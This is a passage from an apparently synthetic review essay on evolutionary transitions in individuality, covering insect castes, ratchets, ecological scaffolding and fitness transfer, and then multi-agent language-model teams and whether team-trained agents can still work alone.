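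This is a small sample. There are thousands of ant species, but they inherited their castes and open nests from the same ancestors, so for this comparison they are closer to one case than to thousands. The sweat bee societies are also much younger than most of the others, which complicates the comparison.

Ant species without queens are evidence against the caste explanation. Chenoweth and colleagues note that many ant lineages lost the queen caste, leaving numerous species in which every female can mate and reproduce. None became solitary. The females' ability to mate is hard to reconcile with Boomsma and Gawne's statement that no lineage with committed castes returned to a state in which helpers can mate. It also suggests that regaining this ability is not enough to produce a solitary species. But these females have worker bodies, without a queen's wings, and may be poor at founding nests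 alone.

The history of mating supports the caste explanation. Boomsma and Gawne argue that committed workers evolved only where a mother mated with one male for life. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

*b* × *r*ₛ > *c* × *r*ₒ,

where *b* is the number of extra siblings a helper raises, *c* is the number of offspring she gives up, and *r*ₛ and *r*ₒ are her relatedness to each. With one father and equal numbers of brothers and sisters, both values of relatedness average 0.5, so helping pays whenever *b* exceeds *c*.

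In several lineages, queens later began to mate with more than one male. In ants, bees and wasps, two equally successful fathers lower a worker's average relatedness to her siblings to 0.375, and a very large number lowers it to about 0.25. Helping then has to produce 1.33 siblings in the first case and 2 in the second for each offspring she gives up. The castes remained after the original condition of single mating disappeared, as expected from a ratchet, because a committed worker cannot leave to breed. However, workers in a large colony may raise more than two siblings for each offspring they give up, in which case selection would still favor helping.

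Insects that lost a caste under easier conditions would help separate the explanations. Chenoweth and colleagues predict that societies can become solitary even after specialized workers or soldiers evolve, if breeding alone becomes easy enough. Some thrips and aphids lost their soldiers, which shows that a physical caste can disappear. But other members of those colonies could still breed, so Boomsma and Gawne would not place them beyond the point of no return. A solitary species descended from ants or vespine wasps would be a much stronger counterexample.

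Experiments could test each explanation more directly. For example, researchers could protect the nests of lone allodapine females from predators. If lone females raise fewer young because of predation, the protected females should raise about as many as each female in a group does.

To test the caste explanation, researchers could start with a bumblebee queen, who founds her nest alone. They would remove each worker as it emerged, keep predators out and supply plenty of food. If the queen still raised daughters able to mate and found nests, committed workers would not be essential to completing the life cycle. Researchers could then withdraw the food or the protection to learn which of the two a solitary queen lacks in nature. If all her daughters still developed as workers, the obstacle would be in how the bees develop, and better conditions alone would not remove it.

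## Whether being hard to undo makes a group one individual

Boomsma and Gawne define a major transition in an insect colony as complete once every member is either a breeder or a helper for life. *Individuality Through Ecology* applies a similar standard to cells, under which individuality has truly evolved at the group level only if something hinders the cells from returning to independent life after outside support ends.

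On both accounts, a group must be hard to undo to count as an individual. But a group whose parts cannot leave is not necessarily an individual, because parts can need one another without forming a unit that reproduces, evolves or acts as one. Dependence can still be evidence that a group is well integrated, though the strength of that evidence varies greatly.

### Why groups last and why they form

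Natural selection cannot favor a trait because it will prevent reversion in the distant future. Both ratchets in the model by Libby and colleagues advance through changes that are useful at the time to cells already living in groups. The ratchets can therefore explain why a group lasted but not how it formed.

Ratchets might also be common among living groups without any selection within a lineage, because groups that happened to become stuck were more likely to remain groups. Suppose that 1,000 young lineages live in groups, and that 100 of them happen to have traits that make a return to solitary life unlikely. In each period that favors solitary life, half of the other lineages revert, but only 5% of the stuck ones do. After ten such periods, about 60 of the stuck lineages and about one of the others still live in groups, so nearly all the remaining groups have a ratchet.

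This sorting of lineages explains why a trait is common among survivors, but not how any lineage acquired it. Suppose a group becomes hard to undo only if it has three traits, each of which one lineage in ten acquires by chance. Only about one lineage in 1,000 would have all three. A type 1 ratchet could bring them together in many more lineages, because each trait also helps the group and therefore tends to spread.

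Sorting also needs many lineages to start with, and the roughly 25 to 50 known origins of multicellularity are too few to make such a rare combination likely. There may have been far more failed origins that left no evidence, but nobody can count them.

Being unable to revert can also drive a lineage extinct when conditions change. If a fifth of the remaining stuck lineages died out in each period, about six would be left at the end instead of 60. They would still outnumber the lineages that could revert easily but had stayed in groups, though the lineages that had reverted might be thriving as single cells.

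Old groups would revert less readily, on average, than young ones under either sorting or a ratchet that tightens within each lineage. An experimenter has to follow the same lineages over time to tell the two apart. Under sorting alone, each lineage stays as easy to undo as it was at the start, and the average changes only because the easily undone lineages drop out.

### Groups that compete before they can hold together

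A group of cells grows when its cells divide, but *Ecological scaffolding*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, points out that a group that cannot produce new groups is an evolutionary dead end. Selection among groups cannot have created the first means of group reproduction, because it works only on groups that already leave successors like themselves.

A scaffold offers a way out of this circle. In *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, Bourrat (2022) describes a model he published with Andrew Black and Paul Rainey in 2020. Cells live on separate patches of food. A single cell colonizes each patch and its descendants multiply there, but they die if they use up the food too soon. At regular intervals, some cells colonize new patches, and the more living cells a patch has, the more new patches its cells colonize.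 Cells cannot move between patches at any other time.

The environment alone makes these groups behave like reproducing organisms. They differ from one another because cells from different groups do not mix, and a new group resembles its parent because it starts from one of the parent's cells. *Individuality Through Ecology* suggests a natural setting, a pond where reeds stand apart and bacteria form a mat around each one. When a mat collapses, bacteria from a neighboring reed can take its place.

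Competition between patches can favor cells that would lose on any shared patch. Suppose fast cells double every hour and slow cells every two hours. Each patch has enough food to produce 1,024 cells, and once the food is gone, the number of living cells halves every hour.

| Time when colonists leave | Living cells on a patch of fast cells | Living cells on a patch of slow cells |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 hours | 1,024 | 32 |
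| After 20 hours | 1 | 1,024 |

If colonists leave after 20 hours, patches of slow-growing cells start about a thousand times as many new patches as patches of fast-growing cells do. Slow growth then spreads, even though it benefits a cell only because the cell shares a patch with its relatives.

Nothing in the model makes the groups hard to undo. If the barriers disappeared, fast-growing mutants would spread across the patches and take over, and the groups would dissolve. Selection can therefore act on groups as units while they are still very easy to break up.

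Philosophers disagree about whether such groups are already individuals. Clarke (2013) describes an organism as the entity that emerges during a transition and to which biologists can properly attribute fitness. She leaves open whether the mechanisms that maintain it must be inside it. She suggests that early in a transition they might be in the environment, as long as they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable.

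Bourrat calls a group Darwinian only if its internal mechanisms enable it to vary, to differ from other groups in fitness and to pass on its traits. If the environment alone does this, the group is only "Darwinian-like". He imagines deer that form herds only because grass grows in patches. Faster herds escape predators more often and leave more offspring herds, but the speed of each deer explains both, so treating the herd as an individual adds nothing to the explanation.

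Bourrat also expects an individual to withstand changes in its surroundings, and it scores higher the more kinds of change it can withstand. A ratchet can raise a group's score on this measure, but it does not show that the group has any internal means of producing new groups.

### What a ratchet does not replace

Bourrat's 2022 model shows what cells would need to replace part of a scaffold. It has 200 patches, and a cell's genotype affects several traits at once, so slow-growing cells are also less likely to leave their patch and better at keeping newcomers out. Bourrat suggests that glue could link these effects, because it takes resources to make, holds cells in place and might block immigrants.

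The scaffold in this model is a ban on moving between patches except at regular intervals. Bourrat lifted the ban after 1,500 cell generations and continued the simulation to 30,000. Under some conditions, stickiness took the place of the ban, so the groups kept the traits they had evolved under it, and small mutations did not displace those traits.

The environment still supplied food in patches, however, and at regular intervals it stopped ordinary reproduction and allowed only one sticky cell per patch to found a new group. The cells had come to supply their own boundary, but the environment still set the timing of their life cycle. The simulations by Doulcier and colleagues likewise changed the size of the patches without removing them.

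In those simulations, a trait can outlast its scaffold only if both the old trait and the new one are stable without the scaffold. A ratchet could meet this requirement, because in the model by Libby and colleagues it entrenches solitary life as well as group life. A population that a scaffold had pushed into group life might then stay in groups after the scaffold was gone, while a population never exposed to the scaffold would stay solitary.

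The scaffold need not cover much of the environment. Doulcier and colleagues simulated 980 patches in 98 sizes, from 100 units of food down to 2, and let particles move only between patches of equal or adjacent size. Coordination evolved on patches with fewer than 39 units and then spread to the larger ones. A group that lives without a scaffold today could therefore have begun in some small, unusual habitat. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that the first cells may have begun in the pores of hydrothermal vents.

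But a ratchet can keep cells dependent on one another without preserving their groups. Suppose a clump of cells founds each patch, the cells evolve so that they can feed only in a crowd, and the patches later merge into one large pool. No cell can go back to living alone, but each can feed in any crowd, so the cells mix freely. The separate groups, their boundaries and their way of producing new groups are all lost, even though the ratchet still prevents a return to solitary life.

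To preserve the groups, the cells would have to produce something that does what the patches did. *Individuality Through Ecology* gives the example of an extracellular matrix, a secreted material that holds cells together. The cells would also need a life cycle. Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron, in *The future of multicellularity research*, suggest that a cycle between single cells and groups could begin under environmental control and gradually come under developmental control. They add that biologists still have no general theory of how life cycles arise.

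When the partners belong to different species, one can be the other's scaffold. An aphid gives *Buchnera* a boundary and a route into the next generation, and the bacterium has never evolved either for itself. Whether these count as outside support depends on which unit is being considered, because the aphid's body is outside the bacterium but part of the partnership.

### Whether fitness moves from the parts to the group

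Michod proposes that specialization transfers fitness from the cells to the group. If he is right, a group seems to become an individual as its cells lose the ability to reproduce alone.

Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat, in *Group transformation*, explain where the group's fitness comes from. If viability and fecundity are averaged over the cells, as before, the group's score is

mean cell score − covariance of *v* and *b*.

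The covariance is negative when cells that are better at surviving are worse at reproducing. In the earlier example of complete specialists, the mean cell score is 0 and the covariance is −0.25, so the group scores 0.25. All of that score comes from cells making up for one another's weaknesses.

Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat accept this arithmetic but reject the idea that anything moves from one level to the other. Fitness is a prediction of how well a type will do in a given environment, and it cannot flow out of a cell. The cells of a body also share a genotype, so it makes no evolutionary sense to call a liver cell fitter than a brain cell. In their view, the contrast between unfit cells and a fit group arises because the model calculates the two values for different environments. When biologists calculate both for the same environment, the values match.

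In response to such criticism, Deborah Shelton and Michod reinterpreted cell fitness as the fitness a cell would have without the group. A difference between that value and the cell's fitness inside the group would indicate that a transition had at least begun. Bourrat replies that a transfer has to actually happen, whereas this comparison concerns what would happen to a cell that left. Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat think the comparison may help decide whether a transition has occurred but point out that it does not explain how.

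They explain the apparent transfer by links between traits, where a change that helps a cell in the group also reduces what it could do alone. This is the same pattern as in a type 1 ratchet. Experimenters can therefore measure what Michod metaphorically calls a transfer by comparing revertants with grouped cells.

As a test of individuality, though, the comparison depends too much on the surroundings. At low density, a lone yeast cell grows in glucose but not in sucrose. By this test, a yeast cluster would come much closer to being an individual in sucrose than in glucose, even though its organization was the same in both.

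### Dependence without joint reproduction

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, begins his account of evolutionary individuals with reproduction, which biologists must first distinguish from growth. Some argue that a plant produced asexually is a continuation of its parent because both have the same genes. By that standard, all the pieces of a broken snowflake cluster would be one individual, even if they competed with one another.

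In his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith treats individuality as a matter of degree. A group scores higher if each new group starts from one or a few cells, if only some members specialize in reproduction, and if the parts are well integrated. Mutual dependence counts toward integration, but the other two measures do not require it. As the group becomes more of an individual, its parts lose much of their own capacity to evolve. In an animal that grows from one cell, the cells differ little genetically, so selection has little to act on, and the descendants of a somatic cell normally die with the body.

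Losing the ability to evolve is different from losing the ability to live alone. The cells of a snowflake yeast cluster can still live alone, but they are so alike that selection among them has little effect. *Buchnera* cannot live outside its aphid host, yet new variants of it can arise and replace older ones inside the insect.

Dependence and joint reproduction also occur in every combination.

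| | The group produces new groups | The members reproduce separately |
|---|---|---|
| The parts can live alone | Snowflake yeast | A herd of deer |
| The parts cannot live alone | Magnetotactic bacteria that live as balls of cells | Fig trees and their wasps |

Fig trees need fig wasps for pollination, and the wasps can breed only in figs, so neither lineage would last without the other. But the trees and wasps reproduce separately, and their offspring have to find each other in every generation. A fig tree and its wasps do not leave offspring as a unit, so selection cannot favor one such unit over another the way it favors one aphid with its *Buchnera* over another.

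Some philosophers therefore use more than one concept of individuality. According to *Pregnant Females as Historical Individuals*, one position in the debate about hosts and their microbes is that some partnerships are physiological individuals but not evolutionary ones. This view fits cases in which the partners work as one body but their lineages remain separate.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey makes a shared reproductive fate part of his definition of a transition. He also considers parts that a lineage generates from within, which may never have lived independently. His cases are transmissible cancers and systems of humans and AI, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). A part that never lived alone has not lost the ability to do so, and it has no earlier solitary state to return to.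 Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers partnerships that might evolve until the two partners replicate as one. By that standard, people would not form a new individual with an AI system just because they could no longer manage without it.

Dependence also does not show where an individual begins and ends. A cell in a worker honeybee's gut depends on the gut, the gut depends on the bee, and the bee depends on the hive. Each of these parts would fail if an experimenter isolated it, so the experiment would not show whether the gut, the bee or the hive was the individual.

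### When dependence is good evidence

Even so, there is a strong case for treating some kinds of dependence as evidence of integration. A part that can reproduce only through the group has no descendants unless the group succeeds, so it gains nothing by leaving. Selection also has many generations to improve how the parts work together. If the parts need one another for several different functions, the whole probably does things that none of them could do alone. Mitochondria, which rely on genes in the cell's nucleus, are an extreme example of such dependence.

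But much weaker dependence is common. Some bacteria, for example, need an amino acid but no particular neighbor to supply it. One-sided dependence can even occur with conflict, as in workerless ants that exploit the hosts they depend on. Experimenters therefore have to test whether a substitute restores an isolated partner, whether each partner fails without the other, and whether the partners pass together into the next generation.

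A failed solitary test is stronger evidence that a group is an individual when parts rarely fail alone in groups that are not individuals. Suppose that parts fail alone in 80% of groups that are individuals by other criteria and in 20% of groups that are not. A biologist who thinks a group is 50% likely to be an individual should then raise that to 80% on learning that its parts fail alone. If parts also fail alone in 60% of groups that are not individuals, the probability rises only to about 57%. In microbial communities, members may lose single functions to partners often enough to make the second case more realistic.

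### Dependence and group decisions

A group that counts as one evolutionary individual may still have no goals and make no decisions. To be an agent, it would have to take in information about its situation and choose what to do based on some goal. When West and colleagues describe a group as a single organism pursuing its own fitness, they are summarizing what selection favors, and a group can fit that description without representing any goal.

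Groups can also make decisions while their members remain free to leave. A committee can vote on a plan even if every member could resign tomorrow. The cells of a *Dictyostelium* slug coordinate to crawl toward light, although they can also live as separate amoebae. It is debatable whether the slug has a goal, but its movement is relevant evidence. Fig trees and their wasps depend on each other far more, but nothing suggests that a tree and its wasps decide anything together.

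The parts' dependence on the group could make group agency more likely to evolve. If parts leave descendants only through the group, selection can favor signals that help them respond together to danger or food. But selection could also produce a group in which each part follows a fixed rule and nothing combines what the parts detect.

To find out whether a group decides, an experimenter has to keep it intact and change its situation. Separating a honeybee from its swarm and seeing it die, for instance, would not be evidence that the swarm makes decisions. The experimenter could instead show some of the swarm's scouts one nest site and other scouts another, then make one site worse. If the swarm combined the scouts' information and changed its destination, that would be evidence of a collective decision.

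## Whether AI agents trained for team roles still work alone

A honeybee soon dies if taken from its swarm, but researchers can take an AI agent out of its team, give it the whole task, and score the result. The agents considered here are language models, which produce text or computer code in response to text. Developers combine them into teams in which, for example, one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it. Digital organisms that evolved under high switching costs often became unable to perform tasks without their neighbors. Whether AI agents can lose abilities in the same way depends partly on how they come to specialize.

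### Roles in the prompt and roles in the weights

A language model's output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it receives while it works. The context includes the prompt (the task and any instructions), messages from other agents, and the results of any tools the model uses.

In context-level specialization, all the agents have the same weights and differ only in their prompts, tools and accumulated context. A Planner and a Reviewer, for example, can be one model with two sets of instructions. In weight-level specialization, training gives the agents different weights for different roles. A developer can undo context-level specialization by deleting the role text, but changing the prompt does not undo weight-level specialization. The two types resemble the flexible workers of sweat bees and the committed workers of honeybees,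 respectively.

Developers sometimes train a team whose agents all share one set of weights, so their roles exist only in the context. Training still changes the shared weights, so the model could become worse at working alone even though no agent has weights specialized for its role. A solo test, which gives a team-trained agent the whole task with no partner, should therefore compare the agent with the model before team training.

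Developers who saved a model's original weights can reload them and recover whatever the model could do alone, an option bees don't have. The reloaded model lacks everything it learned in the team. The experiments below concern what the trained agent itself can still do.

### What happens when the role text is deleted

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied context-level specialization in teams of three agents that used the same model. They tested three models on competition mathematics problems and two of them on science problems. In the version with roles, a Planner breaks the problem down but must not compute or answer, an Executor carries out the plan, and a Reviewer decides whether to submit the answer.

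In the version without roles, all three agents receive the same short prompt, which describes them as three agents solving a problem together and asks each for its current best answer. The number of agents, their order and the number of model calls allowed stay the same.

Yang and colleagues count a division of labor as collapsed if all three agents give their own final answer in the first round, because the team is then three solvers working one after another. Deleting the role text largely removed the specialization, and the team's first submitted answer was no less accurate. The role text had limited what the agents did, but the models could still attempt the whole problem.

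The new prompt asked every agent for an answer, so the experiment does not show what agents would do if the role text were removed and not replaced. The second and third agents had also read earlier messages. Only the first agent in the first round worked from the problem alone, so its answer was close to a solo attempt, but Yang and colleagues report accuracy for the team.

Deleting the roles also changed how often a team could learn from its mistakes. An evaluator with access to the correct answer checked a submission only after the third agent approved it, then returned a pass or a fail with a hint. Teams with roles received fewer of these verdicts because their Reviewers often withheld approval. After a wrong first answer, the teams without roles recovered more often in all five combinations of model and problem set.

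In a further run on 400 mathematics problems, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but forced the team to submit an answer in every round. The share of failed problems that the team later solved rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. Among teams that had received equal numbers of verdicts, the difference in recovery was less than one percentage point and could have been zero. Yang and colleagues describe the main recovery comparison and the forced submissions as exploratory.

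A solo test could go wrong for the same reason. If an isolated Reviewer still had instructions to withhold doubtful answers, it might solve the problem but never submit the solution. The experimenter would then mistake a restriction in the prompt for a lost ability.

Yang and colleagues also tried enforcing the roles through the message format. The Planner's messages had no field for a final answer, so it could not give one, although it could still do calculations. Between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished because the agents ran out of attempts to correct badly formatted messages. This kind of format supports the roles without changing the models' weights.

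### How training could make an agent dependent

Weight-level specialization usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. In a common form, the model attempts the same question several times, and training compares each attempt with the average:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group.

Most versions also divide the result by a measure of how much the rewards vary. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.75. Before the division, the successful attempts have an advantage of 0.25 and become more likely, while the failed one has −0.75 and becomes less likely. If all four earn 1, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training.

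Suppose the reward depends only on the team's result, and a partner corrects every arithmetic mistake an agent makes. Careful and careless attempts then earn the same reward, so training does nothing to preserve the agent's arithmetic. Natural selection likewise stops preserving a cell's gene for making an amino acid that neighboring cells leak.

A skill can survive without protection, however. Mutation keeps altering a cell's unused genes, but a model's unused skill changes only if the weights it relies on change. Training on other questions can change them, since many skills share the same weights. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting loss of skill forgetting, and it can happen whenever a model trains on a narrow range of tasks. An agent's role in a team could narrow its training in this way.

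Reward can also favor the loss directly. If a small model cannot do two jobs well at once, getting worse at its partner's job may free capacity for its own job. The team then scores higher, but the agent scores lower when it works alone, as in a type 1 ratchet.

An agent can also fail when working alone without having lost any skill. If it has learned to work from a partner's plan, it has nothing to work from when the plan is missing. The digital organisms that relied on a neighbor's message had the same problem.

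### Exchanging agents is not the same as isolating them

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents on puzzles, mathematics and programming. In one task, the pair had to find a route across a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles. A Tool agent wrote a program that printed a list of moves, and a Plan agent checked the list and decided on the final version. Both agents started as the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and trained together for 150 steps, each with its own copy of the weights.

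The team ran a swap test, exchanging trained agents between roles to see how specialized each had become for its own.

| System | Routes solved |
|---|---|
| One untrained agent | 5% |
| Two untrained agents with role prompts | 10% |
| Either agent, trained and tested alone | 11% and 14.5% |
| Two agents trained alone, then combined | 16% |
| Two agents trained together | 96% |
| The same two agents with their roles exchanged | 6% |

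The fall from 96% to 6% shows that the two agents were not interchangeable. Once exchanged, they did worse than the untrained pair. But neither the main results nor the appendix includes a solo test of the agents trained together. The solo scores in the table are from untrained agents and agents trained alone.

The swap test can't fill this gap because it puts both agents into unfamiliar jobs at the same time. The agent trained to check routes now has to write a program, and if it writes a list of moves instead, there is nothing to run. Its partner, also in a role it never practiced, then has to fix the attempt. One agent's poor fit for its new job is enough to ruin the pair's score, whatever the other agent can do.

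The Tool agent might even do well alone. According to Zhao and colleagues, it learned to write standard route-finding algorithms, and its program can print a complete list of moves, which an experimenter could submit directly. The Plan agent might do much worse alone because it would have to find the route by reasoning, without the program's output. A swap test gives a single score for the pair, so it would not show whether only one agent depends on the other.

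A swap test can also miss dependence. If two agents have the same weights, exchanging them changes nothing, even if neither can do the task alone. Zhao and colleagues also trained a pair with shared weights, and it solved 96% of the routes. This shows that a model of this size can learn both roles, so the agents with separate weights probably failed in each other's roles because they had not practiced them.

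Whether the shared-weight pair can work "alone" depends on what counts as an agent. A developer could run one copy of the model and have it play both roles in turn. If an agent is a set of weights, this agent works alone, but if each role with its own context is an agent, there are still two.

Zhao and colleagues describe a clear case of learning to use a partner's output. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the Tool agent worked out a path for the box. Before training, the Plan agent followed that path itself and walked into a wall. After training, it moved behind the box, then pushed it along the path. Because this skill requires a path, if the Plan agent failed alone, the experimenter should have an ordinary program supply one before concluding that the agent had lost an ability.

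The rewards in these experiments also preserved some solo skills. Each agent's reward was the team's result plus a score for its own work. In the programming task, four fifths of the Coder's own score depended on how many reference tests its program passed, which is nearly the same as rewarding it for solving the problem alone.

Another version rewarded agents only for the team's success and for using the correct format. A pair of larger agents, with 8 billion weights each, still solved 89% of the routes, compared with 93% under the full reward. Agents trained this way would be better subjects for a solo test because their reward did little to preserve abilities that a partner could supply.

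### A specialized Coder tested alone

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-OPD*, tested a team-trained agent alone. They trained a Coder, which writes programs, together with a Tester, which writes a test input and the expected output. They used distillation, in which a larger model acts as a teacher, rather than rewarding the team's result. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the student writes, the teacher estimates how likely it would have been to write the same token. Training then makes the student more likely to write the tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did.

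To make the agents specialize, Zhong and colleagues had the teacher score every token twice, once with a description of the student's role and once with a description of the partner's role. For the Coder, the training signal for a token is

log(*C*/*S*) + *λ* log(*C*/*T*),

where *S* is the probability that the student gave the token, and *C* and *T* are the probabilities that the teacher gave it as a Coder and as a Tester. The first term is ordinary distillation. The second favors tokens that suit a Coder better than a Tester, and *λ* sets its strength. The table shows the signal when *S* is 0.2 and *λ* is 0.1, the value used in the main experiments.

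| Teacher as Coder, *C* | Teacher as Tester, *T* | Ordinary term | Role term before weighting | Total signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.62 |

In all three rows, the Coder still learns to write the token. At this strength, the role term shifts the emphasis of training but rarely reverses it, so skills both roles need keep improving.

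The students started as copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Swapping the trained Coder and Tester lowered the team's accuracy even when *λ* was zero. Raising *λ* to 0.1 increased that loss by 3.80 percentage points, and raising it to 0.4 added only another 1.22. Swapping the untrained agents did not lower accuracy, as expected, because their weights were identical.

Over the same range of *λ*, the Coder's accuracy when working alone varied no more than it normally does between training runs. Stronger specialization therefore made the agents harder to exchange but did not measurably reduce how well the Coder worked without its partner.

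That comparison is with a Coder from a team trained without the role term. Both Coders went through team training with the same teacher, so the comparison would not reveal a loss that team training caused in both. A comparison with the untrained model would show such a loss.

| System, 1.7 billion weights per agent | LiveCodeBench | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone, one attempt | 16.69% | 16.44% | 3.76% |
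| Untrained model alone, revising its own work | 12.80% | 10.56% | 1.21% |
| Model trained alone by reinforcement learning, one attempt | 19.54% | 17.24% | 3.15% |
| Untrained team | 20.69% | 20.04% | 6.55% |
| Team trained by distillation | 27.77% | 26.00% | 11.52% |

The columns are three sets of programming problems. The Coder would have lost some of its ability to work alone if it scored below the first row when tested without a partner under the same conditions. The second row shows that the untrained model does worse when it has to keep revising its own program without feedback from a partner. An experimenter who gave the untrained model one attempt and the trained agent several could therefore mistake this effect for damage from team training.

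The Coder is also the agent least likely to show a loss, because its team role has it practice writing programs at every training step, and that is all the solo test requires. The Tester writes no programs during training, so asking it to solve the problem alone would be a harder test.

Very strong specialization did harm the team. When Zhong and colleagues raised *λ* to 0.5, average accuracy in both programming and mathematics fell below that of teams trained without the role term. They argue that training at that strength makes the agents behave differently without teaching either to solve the task. They trained only one team at each value for this comparison, so small differences may be due to chance.

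### Training on the team's result alone

A reward that depends only on the team's result gives dependence a better chance to develop. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, trained a model with 27 billion weights in a team with three larger models, whose weights they kept fixed. They used eight tasks, which ranged from graduate-level science questions to drug design, and three ways of working together:

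- In LLM-Blender, every model proposes an answer, and the system then ranks the proposals and merges the best.
- In Multiagent Debate, the models answer separately, read one another's answers and revise their own.
- In SLM-MUX, several models answer in parallel, and the system bases its final answer on their outputs.

Everything the trained model wrote during an attempt received the same reward. That reward was full if the team's final answer was right and zero if it was wrong, whether or not the model's own answer was right.

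Even so, the trained model usually got better at working alone. It outscored the original model in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and method, and its average gain was 5.3 percentage points. The largest gain, on the graduate-level science questions, was 20.2 points. Its team improved by an average of 4.8 points with LLM-Blender, 4.0 with debate and 5.4 with SLM-MUX.

On average, training helped the model about as much alone as in the team, which does not fit the pattern of a type 1 ratchet. In the other three combinations, the trained model did not beat the original when working alone, so it may have lost some ability on particular tasks.

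The result is less surprising because each model on these teams attempts the whole question. When the trained model finds the right answer, the team is more likely to find it too, so the reward favors the same skill that a solo test measures. If the partners always solve a question without the trained model's help, every attempt earns the same reward, and training on that question doesn't change the model. Such a team is closer to a group of generalists than to one with a division of labor. The result could differ if a partner always took over one part of the task.

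Feng and colleagues also trained copies of the model on their own correctness, using two standard methods, GRPO and DAPO. These copies usually helped the team too, but not always. On a set of multilingual questions, DAPO raised the model's solo score by 6.2 points and lowered the score of its SLM-MUX team by 3.6. GRPO raised the solo score by 2.6 points and lowered the team's by the same amount. This is like a ratchet working in the other direction, since training the model to work alone made it less useful to its team.

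Narrow solo training lowered team scores more on unfamiliar problems. On olympiad mathematics problems outside the models' training, teams containing a solo-trained model scored 20 to 25 points below a team with the original model, while the team with the team-trained model scored 7.5 points above that baseline. Feng and colleagues suggest that solo training had made the model concentrate on trying to solve overly hard problems by itself. Forgetting could also have lowered the scores, but a team score doesn't distinguish a lost skill from a change in how the model works with others.

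A solo score is also a poor guide to what an agent adds to its team. Feng and colleagues measured that contribution by removing one model at a time and recording how far the team's score fell. If a team scores 80% with a model and 78% without it, the model contributes two points. They compared contributions with solo scores in five groups of models and three families of methods. Twelve of the 15 comparisons showed no statistically significant relationship, and the strongest correlation was 0.29, where 1 is perfect. How entrenched an agent is in its team is likewise distinct from how well it can work alone.

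### Small models and short training runs

Dependence had little time to develop in any of these experiments. The agents trained by Zhao and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights and went through 150 training steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step reduced an agent's solo accuracy by 0.01% of its current value. An agent that started at 16.69% would still score about 16.4% after 150 steps, a drop well within the variation Zhong and colleagues found when they tested the same model repeatedly. After 5,000 steps, it would score about 10.1%, and the loss would be obvious.

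The individual weights also changed very little. Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, and with their method each update typically moves a weight by no more than about that amount. Their batch sizes imply about two updates per step, so a weight that moved in the same direction every time would change by about 0.0003 in total. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and is the closest counterpart to the steady mutation of an unused gene. In its usual form and at their settings, it would shrink each weight by only about three millionths of its value over the whole run.

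Yet these small changes raised the pair's accuracy on the route task from 10% to 96%. Much of that improvement may have come from using existing abilities differently rather than building new ones. If so, a skill that an agent stopped showing after such a short training run might still be largely intact in its weights.

The effect of model size is harder to predict. A small model has less spare capacity, so it may gain more by giving up a skill that its partner supplies. A larger model could more easily keep skills it no longer uses, but developers may also train it for much longer. Feng and colleagues trained a larger model than the others, and it improved at working alone, but its reward and way of working with partners also differed, so the result cannot be attributed to its size.

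A more direct test would compare three copies of one model. One copy would stay untrained, another would train alone, and the third would train on the same problems with a partner that always did one essential part of the task, such as writing the code. The team's reward would depend only on the final result. Researchers would test all three copies alone at regular intervals during a long run, both on the whole task and on the partner's part.

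The copy that trains alone is necessary because solo training can also lower solo scores. Solo training reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on CodeContests from 15.75% to 12.12% in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A similar fall after team training would therefore not show that having a partner caused it.

If the team-trained copy did worse alone than the other two, researchers could look for the cause by changing one thing at a time.

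| Reason for a low solo score | What should raise the score |
|---|---|
| The role text restricts what the agent does | Deleting the role text |
| The agent needs its partner's output | Supplying that output from an ordinary program |
| The skill remains in the weights, but the agent no longer uses it | A few steps of solo training |
| Team training erased the skill | Only much longer training, or reloading the original weights |

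If an agent regained its solo score after a few training steps, its weights probably still held most of what it needed to work alone. The yeast revertants that quickly formed clusters again are a similar case.

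## What is lost when an AI team is replaced by one agent

An agent that still works well alone may be a poor replacement for its team, because several agents can work on different parts of a task at once and check one another's results. The loss from going back to one agent is the difference between the team's performance and that agent's, in quality, time and computing. In the model by Libby and colleagues, the corresponding measure is a revertant's fitness compared with that of the group it left.

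### One model in nine roles

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to play every member of a small company. One copy acts as chief executive. It reads the task, hires up to eight specialists and writes a role description for each. The specialists are copies with the same weights, so their specialization comes entirely from their context. They work at the same time, share files, post on a message board and can read everything a colleague has written, including its reasoning.

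The model has 120 billion weights and uses 12 billion of them for any one token. After briefly learning from examples, it went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 147 kinds of task. Training added up what the organization earned on a task, compared the total with other attempts, and applied the result equally to every token any member had written, without estimating who had contributed what. Each attempt had a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, so an organization that worked in parallel could earn more before time ran out.

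The trained model did better as an organization with up to eight specialists than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The average difference was 3.6 percentage points. The table shows some of these results and results for two substitutes for the organization. In one, a single agent has to keep working until it has written as many tokens as the organization did. In the other, eight agents attempt the task separately and another copy of the model picks one of their answers.

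| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, working longer | Eight separate agents | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
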